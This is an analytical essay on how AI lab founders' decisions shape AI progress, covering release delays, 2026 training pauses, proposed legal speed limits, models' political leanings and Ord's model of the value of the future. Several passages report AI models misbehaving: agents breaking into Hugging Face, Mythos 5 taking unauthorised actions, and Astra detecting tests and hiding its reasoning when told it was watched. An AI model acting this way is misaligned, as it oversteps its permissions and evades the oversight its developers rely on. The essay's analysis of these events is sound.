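In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. The company said people could use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam, and that it wanted to try a more cautious way of publishing. The decision fitted Dario Amodei's view that OpenAI should scale its models quickly and release them slowly. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

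Others caught up before OpenAI published the full GPT-2. In August two master's students at Brown University published their own model of the same size, and Nvidia announced one with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI's decision therefore delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months, although OpenAI took nine to publish its own. Withholding GPT-2 probably did not delay GPT-3, because OpenAI's researchers could keep using the full model. The warning may even have sped up the field slightly by drawing attention to GPT-2, though nobody has measured this.

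### Claude and ChatGPT in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose not to release it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), the company explained that it had prioritized using the model for safety research over releasing it to the public, and that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. No law or customer required Anthropic to hold the model back, so the decision reflects the founders' views more clearly than most.

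OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, calling it a research preview and asking users for feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. Altman now calls it a "bumbling preview", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's managers had hurried the release after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot.

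If Claude could have been ready for the public in July, Anthropic's restraint delayed the first popular chatbot of this kind by up to five months. Anthropic could not have delayed it much longer, however cautious its founders were, because OpenAI was able to release one. If rumours about Claude did make OpenAI hurry, Anthropic offset part of the delay by having built Claude at all.

Other companies responded to ChatGPT within four months. Google demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly to protect its reputation. In December 2022 its managers declared a "code red", and by 21 March 2023 it had opened its chatbot, Bard, to the first users. Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine in February, and Baidu and Anthropic released theirs in March. Google's caution was also a release norm, and Google abandoned it after a rival ignored it.

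ChatGPT therefore let the public use several companies' chatbots sooner, even though Google already had the underlying technology. Its effect on more advanced AI is much less certain, with guesses ranging from 1 to 16 weeks. The two decisions of 2022 suggest that a single lab can speed up the field more easily than slow it down. A release gives all of the lab's rivals a reason to hurry, while holding back delays public access only until another lab releases something similar.

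### The restricted releases of 2026

A lab can also offer a model to selected users first. By February 2026 Anthropic had trained a model at the level of Mythos but had not finished its safeguards against hacking. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), the company let a few partners use it for cyber defence and released it to the public in June. Amodei gave this account in October in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had accused Anthropic of simply wanting to build superintelligence before anyone else. He estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

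The government then imposed its own limits. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials decided the model had similar capabilities.

If the officials were right, OpenAI had a comparable model within about five months of Anthropic. Anthropic's own restraint probably delayed public access to such abilities by close to four months, but continuing it into the autumn would have achieved little more. The official limits affected both labs, so it was harder for OpenAI to take the customers Anthropic had lost.

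OpenAI held back its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, more briefly. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and testing after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. The safety testers found that Astra recognised a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe.

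OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September anyway, at first to selected organisations, and said the public version would refuse advanced hacking requests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 less than three weeks later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's caution probably delayed Astra's general abilities by a few weeks at most. It had more effect on who could use the model for hacking, which is mainly a character effect.

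### The training pauses

A lab that holds back a finished model can still use it to build the next one. A pause in training slows that work, and OpenAI and Anthropic each announced more than one such pause in 2026.

| Announced | Lab | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | A few weeks |
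| 31 August | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No fixed period |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

The summer pauses were largely responses to accidents. OpenAI paused after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links Anthropic's pause to two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models. Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

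SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated slowdown or pause as early as June. In September, Amodei (2026) set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* how the industry might slow down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones they had then. By the summer of 2026, AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what badly aligned agents might do with greater abilities. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. If he is right, the value of a delay depends on its timing as well as its length.

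His plan has three steps. Each lab gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets others check the company's work but does not slow it down. Rival companies would also need an antitrust exemption before they could agree to slow down.

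Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei published the second part of his essay. The company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January so that it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and the company is moving more than a hundred additional staff to safety and related work.

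Outsiders cannot check the dates because, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches adds that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month". It still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The products customers could buy were less affected. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it has since paused the general release of newer frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

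### What a six-week delay can change

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The median lead in recent years has been about seven weeks, so the delay would use up 86 percent of it, but less than half of a three-month lead. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now holds up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then.

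A delay that costs Anthropic six weeks need not cost the world six weeks. The date at which any lab first reaches a capability is

first arrival = the earliest of (each lab's planned date + its delay)

Suppose lab A would reach a capability in week 0, lab B in week 7 and lab C in week 14. If only A waits six weeks, the capability arrives in week 6 and A is still first. If only A waits twelve weeks, B reaches it first in week 7, so A's last five weeks of waiting change who leads but not when the capability arrives. If only B waits, the arrival date does not change. If all three wait twelve weeks, the capability arrives twelve weeks later.

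One lab's restraint can therefore delay the frontier by no more than its lead, unless rivals slow down in response. They might if they feel less pressure or if customers expect more caution, but Google's run of releases that autumn gives little sign of this. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was ahead. If Google or OpenAI was, the six-week delay may have had no direct effect on when any capability arrived.

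The same limit applies between countries. Amodei puts American labs at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American lab slowed down and no Chinese lab did, they could delay the frontier by only about that long before a Chinese lab took the lead. His "extra year or two" is longer, so it would require either Chinese labs to slow down too or a wider American lead, which he hopes export controls on chips will provide. thezvi thinks he understates the American advantage, especially since a Chinese lab that caught up might not push the frontier much further. A lab that learns partly by following others would also slow down when they did.

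### Two proposals for joint limits

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law binding every frontier developer. The government, or testers it licenses, would examine developers' models and could block training or use if the safeguards were inadequate. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors with no human involvement.

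Anthropic is trying out a shorter pause. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make future models more capable. They may still use it for safety and security work, so the company has to decide which research counts as safety.

The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If it makes research g times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days delays progress by

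w × (1 − 1/g) days

With g = 1.5, waiting 14 days delays progress by less than 5 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days delays it by 20 to 30. With g = 10, the delays rise to about 13 days and 54 to 81 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI is only a useful assistant, and a much larger one as AI takes over the research, which is when Amodei most wants people to have time to study each model. A 60-day wait would also limit the number of generations that could help build their successors to six a year, however fast the models worked.

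Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the models. The essay says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and cites it as a reason for shared standards. Without them, a lab that slows down cannot know whether its rivals are doing the same.

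OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent milestone. If these are natural logarithms, the average uncertainty has fallen from the equivalent of choosing among 2.7 equally likely options to choosing among 2.1.

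The measure would be hard to enforce. Labs divide text into different units and train on different data, so their scores may not be comparable. Perplexity may also miss gains from reasoning training done after pretraining, so a lab could keep improving its models that way without crossing the limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

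Amodei's version, which relies on law, seems more likely to delay AI, because a lab that expects rivals to cheat has a strong reason to leave a voluntary agreement. But a law needs reliable inspectors. thezvi doubts that required tests and audits would have much effect without clear consequences, and reports that labs have not given embedded evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

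### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes rules to serve its own interests. Sacks worries that a large lab can pay for lawyers and audits and wait for months, while a start-up cannot. In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about the November essay, and added that it discussed aligning AI at length but never discussed aligning the officials who could shut AI down.

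Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replies that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say about the dangers. That seems plausible, but it answers only part of the charge, because a sincere founder can still propose rules that protect his company. A better answer is that Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up building products on existing models would not have to wait or pay for audits. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) similarly proposed capping the yearly growth of frontier capabilities while exempting companies below a high threshold from licences and audits. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies more generally that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

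Exemptions help a new company only until it approaches the frontier, where it would face the same costs as much richer rivals. Joint limits could also keep the current leaders ahead. In September Amodei said one advantage of coordination was that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is less attractive to a company in fifth place. But a waiting period that applied only to the most capable new models would give followers time to catch up. Which effect was larger would depend on the details of the law, so Sacks has identified a real risk, but such a rule could avoid it.

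Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of this distrust but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He does not want Amodei or the rest of the industry to set the pace of the race, because Anthropic is winning it, and he sees regulation as the way to change companies' incentives.

The founders cannot pass such a law themselves. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's September essay, which meant that the heads of four leading labs had publicly agreed that the field should slow down. They most needed help from the US and Chinese governments, neither of which had agreed. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

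## How long founders' choices last

Anthropic's pledge to pause and Meta's first policy on open weights each lasted only a few years. Founders might have a longer effect through the values they give their models, such as honesty or obedience. Hundreds of millions of people consult the leading models, and the behavior they get used to may influence what they expect of later models. But a lab can retrain a model or rewrite its instructions at any time, so a model's values may not outlast a policy.

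### Political differences between models

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compares how 19 language models describe 3,991 politically important people. The researchers tested each model in November and December 2024 in whichever of the six official United Nations languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) it supports. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini, Grok 1.5, two of Meta's Llama models, and others from China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East.

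For each person, the researchers first asked a model for a description, without hinting that they were interested in its attitude. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked how favourably it portrayed the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They converted the answers to evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, so "neutral" is 0.5 and "positive" is 0.75. Asking for a description is closer to ordinary use than giving the model a political questionnaire, on which its answers can change with the wording of the questions.

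They also had GPT-4 label each person with some of 61 tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged each model's scores for everyone with the same tag. A model that portrays half of the EU's supporters neutrally and half positively would score 0.625 for the support tag. Nobody systematically checked the labels, but they were the same for every model, so mistakes shouldn't create differences between models.

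Models from different regions rated people differently, in mostly predictable ways. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arabic countries were relatively unfavourable to them. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models mostly rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher.

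Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was the American model most favourable to people with progressive social values, and Meta's models resembled it. xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled it. In China, Baidu's model favoured people associated with central planning, while Alibaba's favoured those associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups.

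### Founders, companies, countries or training data

The "creators" in the paper's title are mainly regions and companies, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what caused the differences between models. Their results give little support to the idea that a model's leanings resemble those of its lab's founder. Musk was already suing Altman when they ran their tests, yet the two men's companies had made models with similar leanings. A country's laws or culture can't be the whole explanation either, because Baidu's and Alibaba's models differ even though both companies are Chinese. Buyl and colleagues suggest a commercial reason, since Baidu seems to aim its model at the Chinese market and Alibaba seems to want to compete abroad.

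The same model also portrayed people differently when the researchers changed the language of the question, which its founder's views cannot explain. The effect may be modest among European languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models stayed on the economic left of a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, although their exact positions moved.

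*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested whether models simply absorb the politics of their training text, as the language effect might suggest. It compared the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models. The base versions had gone through only pretraining, while the chat versions had also gone through post-training, in which the company teaches the model how to answer people. Bladon and Bent described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They then swapped the countries and reversed the question to remove any preference for a particular position or word.

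Six of the seven base models were close to neutral between countries, including the base version of Alibaba's Qwen, although it had learned mainly from Chinese text. After post-training, Qwen favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. The fourth, Yi from 01.AI, moved slightly against China.

The evidence for a general pattern is fairly weak. If each model had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would happen one time in eight. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives a probability of about 3 percent. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. The models were small, and the base versions may have had preferences that the questions did not reveal.

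Still, Qwen's shift is too large to dismiss, and it happened during post-training, which Alibaba controlled. We would expect a founder's views to enter a model at that stage if the founder wanted them there, but so would the influence of hired raters, government rules and commercial aims. To separate the founder's influence from that of the rest of the company, we need a case in which the founder visibly intervened.

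### Grok under Musk

In 2025 a user asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which Musk has long worried about.

xAI made some of its changes through the system prompt, a set of instructions that a company places ahead of the user's question. Fortune (2025) reported in July that new instructions told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. To measure the effect of such changes, the New York Times put 41 political questions from a research institute at the University of Chicago to Grok, using the system prompts xAI had written at different times. The newspaper found that instructions such as one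 to be "politically incorrect" had moved the answers to the right, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* recounts.

Musk did not get everything he wanted. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). xAI reversed some of the changes after they led Grok to make extreme statements. Later adjustments brought Grok closer to neutrality, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

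Musk's views could also reach users without anyone writing them into the instructions. AFP found that Grok looked up his posts before saying whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, though it did not do so for most questions (reported via SpaceDaily). The Grok 4 system prompt printed in *Don't Change My View* (2025) instructed the model to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on subjective political questions. A company's instructions are therefore not enough to predict how its model will behave.

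A newer comparison suggests that Grok has changed again. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking for an opinion. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to suit both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. This change fits Musk's complaints that Grok was too "woke", but the experiment could not show whether anyone intended it or who ordered it.

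Grok is good evidence that a founder can change a model's values, at least temporarily. Before Musk's interventions, tests by Buyl and colleagues found that Grok resembled the models of two rival companies, so his ownership of xAI had not been enough to set Grok apart. He had to intervene repeatedly. Few other chief executives would have publicly promised to change a single answer overnight, so another chief executive probably would not have had the same effect. But the effect was short-lived, since xAI could undo an instruction as quickly as it had added one.

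Instructions are also an unreliable way to change a model. *Prompt Governance* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about whether system prompts make models behave as their writers intend. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple instructions to be unbiased did little to reduce models' preference for particular countries' accounts of history. The values a model acquires in training may therefore last longer than those its company adds in a prompt, although the company can train the next model differently.

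### Written rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are long public documents that describe how each company's models should behave. They cover much more than politics, including when a model should refuse a request and whose instructions it should follow if they conflict. The Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules limit what other businesses can tell the model to do, and those businesses can limit what users can tell it to do.

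OpenAI and Anthropic, like xAI, write their own rules, but a long company document is harder to trace to one founder than Musk's promise to fix an answer. Altman and Amodei run the companies and could press for changes, though the drafting may reflect the judgement of specialists on their staff. If so, the founders contribute partly by choosing those specialists and giving them authority. OpenAI's founders contributed to its early safety research in a similar way.

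Timoneda notes that the human raters who judge a model's answers during training apply the rules together with their own opinions. This can produce odd results, such as Claude giving an opinion on abortion to 35 percent of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else. OpenAI's model engaged with everyone on the subject and moved towards each user's view. Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness, so its leaders probably did not want Claude to treat users so unequally. Some model values are by-products of training that nobody chose.

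Publishing the rules may help them last, because customers and critics can object when a company removes one. However, Anthropic's pledge to pause was also public, and objections did not save it. Governments have also begun to treat the instructions given to models as something officials can inspect or constrain. Neumann and colleagues discuss two examples, the American executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* and the EU's Code of Practice.

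### Whether competition will wash model values out

The most direct debate about how long these choices will last is in MacAskill and Davidson's *The importance of AI character* (2026). They use "AI character" to mean a model's values, including those that come from the instructions and filters around it. They think these values will matter a great deal as AI systems advise leaders and run organisations. In one of their examples, a general planning a coup tells an AI to make a new regiment loyal to him alone. An AI that only follows instructions complies, while one with different values refuses and reports him.

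MacAskill and Davidson then consider the objection that competition and users' wishes will leave little room for a lab's choices. Customers may reward the most helpful model, or armed forces may insist on one that never refuses. Companies might also let users customise a model's values, so the lab's choice would be only a default. A user who dislikes the default can rewrite the instructions, split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts or fine-tune an open model.

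*LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, found that models shifted their answers substantially towards whatever political identity a user declared. The user's politics may therefore affect such a model's answers more than the founder's do. But the tendency to agree with users itself comes from training, and some systems in Timoneda's experiment showed it far less than others.

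MacAskill and Davidson first reply that competition constrains companies only loosely. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ noticeably, yet their makers all have customers. In future there may be only a handful of leading companies, perhaps just one at the crucial time, and AI may advance too fast for the market to punish choices that make little difference to profit. Users may also accept many kinds of answer when they have no firm idea of what a good one looks like, such as when they ask an AI how to decide whom to vote for.

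This reply is convincing about the present, since all six systems in Timoneda's experiment were on the market and they handled abortion in very different ways. The idea of a single company free of competition is more speculative, because the leading labs are now so closely matched. More importantly, a founder's freedom to choose a system's values does not make that choice last. If the system would sell with either of two sets of values, a successor can replace the founder's choice with the other. Musk had enough freedom to change Grok several times, which is partly why none of the changes lasted.

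They also argue that some improvements would cost a company almost nothing and do a lot of good. Constitutional crises are rare, so customers won't choose a model for how it behaves in one. If a rule against helping with coups comes up in one conversation in a million, and every user it affects leaves for a rival, the company loses one user per million conversations. Urging people to reflect on their values in every conversation would lose it 1,000 users, even if only one in a thousand left.

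The best reason to expect some values to survive commercial pressure seems to be that they cost companies little to keep. A promise to stop training while rivals continue costs a company money for as long as it applies, but a rule for rare emergencies costs little until one comes. The rule may then obstruct a president or a general who can replace the supplier. Governments may also act against such a rule before any emergency, as the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows. Low-cost rules are therefore most likely to last if they don't limit anything a government already wants to do. Dropping them may also cost nothing, so they can disappear through neglect when a company trains its next model.

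MacAskill and Davidson's third argument is path-dependence, meaning that an early choice affects which later choices are attractive. They think the public has no firm expectations yet about whether an AI should have ethical commitments of its own or simply carry out any legal instruction. People who first get used to AIs with commitments may be horrified by one that helps with something unethical, while people who first get used to obedient AIs may resent one that refuses. Companies would then build what people expected, and laws might follow. Early choices could also last because employees resist changing what they have always done, later models learn from data that earlier ones produced, and each generation of AI helps develop the next.

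If this is right, a founder's early choice could spread well beyond one lab and survive that founder's departure, but so far this is mainly a plausible account. Grok's repeated changes show that one product's past behaviour doesn't constrain its owner much, and Qwen's large shift suggests that a company can considerably change a model's leanings in post-training, whatever the model learned earlier. Expectations about AI in general may be harder to change than a single product. But several labs are shaping those expectations at once, with models that behave differently, so it would be hard to credit the result to one founder.

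MacAskill and Davidson add that powerful people will eventually make demands of AI, so it would be better to work out acceptable terms beforehand. The American government, for instance, won't want an AI that might try to overthrow it, and China's leaders won't want foreign military systems that might do the same to them. Agreeing on such limits early could prevent a chaotic struggle later. This is good advice, but it supports much of the sceptics' point, because governments would decide which values were acceptable. A founder who helped bring about an agreement might have a lasting effect by shaping its terms, or might only have made an inevitable settlement happen sooner.

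### The value of an earlier or better future

How much it matters whether a difference lasts depends on what we compare it with. The philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to put a change of date and a change of quality on the same scale. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, imagines a graph of how valuable the state of the world is at each moment, from now until humanity's end. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve:

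V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

Here v(t) is the value per year at time t, and τ is the number of years until the end. The method requires that we can measure value at each time and add it up, which some ethical theories reject. Ord also gives a year in the distant future the same weight as an equally good year now.

Suppose that a year is worth 1 now and will be worth 2 at the end, and that somebody moves all progress forward by one year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because of an asteroid, then the world skips a year worth 1 and gains an extra year worth 2 at the end. The net gain is 1. In general it is approximately

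(value per year at the end − value per year now) × years gained

But when humanity ends might also depend on progress. If people will destroy themselves soon after inventing some weapon, advancing progress by a year brings both the invention and the end a year closer. The world then loses a year worth 1 and gets nothing in return. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that gets steadily better. You reach the best songs sooner, but you hear the same album minus one good song. Ord argues that the usual case for speeding up progress depends on what will eventually end humanity, not that progress is bad.

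Suppose that a founder's choice makes every year better by 0.01, or 1 percent of what a year is worth today. If humanity lasts another million years and the improvement never fades, it is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. That is 10,000 times the gain from AI arriving a year early. If the early arrival also brought humanity's end forward by a year, it would be a loss instead, and the improvement would be 10,000 times as large as that loss.

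### How long a difference has to last

Few improvements last for a million years, and Ord points out that many of them would have happened later anyway. He allows for this with a decay curve that reduces an effect over time. A simple version uses a half-life, the time in which an effect falls to half its size. If the half-life is h years, the improvement is worth

∫ 0.01 × 2^(−t/h) dt = 0.01 × h ÷ ln 2

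This equals 1, the size of the one-year timing effect, when h = 100 × ln 2, or about 69 years.

| Half-life of the improvement | Total value | Equally large timing effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.07 | About 4 weeks |
| 10 years | 0.14 | About 7.5 weeks |
| 69 years | 1 | 1 year |
| 1,000 years | 14 | 14 years |
| Never fades | 10,000 | 10,000 years |

With these numbers, an improvement needs a half-life about 69 times as long as a change in AI's arrival date to matter as much. If removing a leading lab today would delay AI by seven weeks, a founder's 1 percent improvement would need a half-life of about nine years. That is conceivable, given that about half of the young firms in the Stanford study still had their founder's employment model. If OpenAI brought AI forward by three years, the half-life would have to be about 208 years, far longer than anything we have seen from an AI lab.

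The 69-year figure also depends on the assumptions. If a founder makes each year better by 0.1 instead of 0.01, the required half-life falls to about 7 years. If a year at the end is worth 101 instead of 2, arriving a year early gains 100 and the required half-life rises to about 6,900 years. A permanent improvement is worth more the longer humanity lasts, but a longer future increases the gain from arriving early only if the final years also become more valuable.

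Timing effects can fade too. In Ord's model a whole civilisation moves forward by a year, which he thinks might take about a year's work from everyone alive. An AI lab advances only one technology, and if there is an overhang, late starters may soon catch up. The gain from a temporary advance depends on the value of a year when the advance ends, rather than at the end of humanity. If the value of a year has risen from 1 to 1.1 by the time others catch up, arriving a year early gains only 0.1. An improvement that starts at 0.01 a year and halves every 7 years is worth about as much in total.

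A founder's influence may also not fade at a steady half-life. Ord discusses the possibility of lock-in, in which the values guiding humanity at a particular time become permanent. Most of a founder's influence could then disappear within a decade while a small part lasted indefinitely. In the example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the improvement permanent is worth 10,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1, as much as arriving a year early. Nobody can estimate such a chance for a real founder with any confidence, and lock-in could preserve a founder's bad values as easily as good ones.

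A safety practice, unlike an improvement to everyday life, may not need to last. If it prevents a catastrophe that humanity could never recover from, the benefit remains even if the lab abandons the practice the following year. Ord calculates that, if humanity could otherwise last a million years, raising its chance of surviving the near future by one part in a million is roughly as important as advancing all progress by a year. For this kind of character effect, a practice that lasts three years can matter more than one that lasts thirty, if it is in force when the danger comes.
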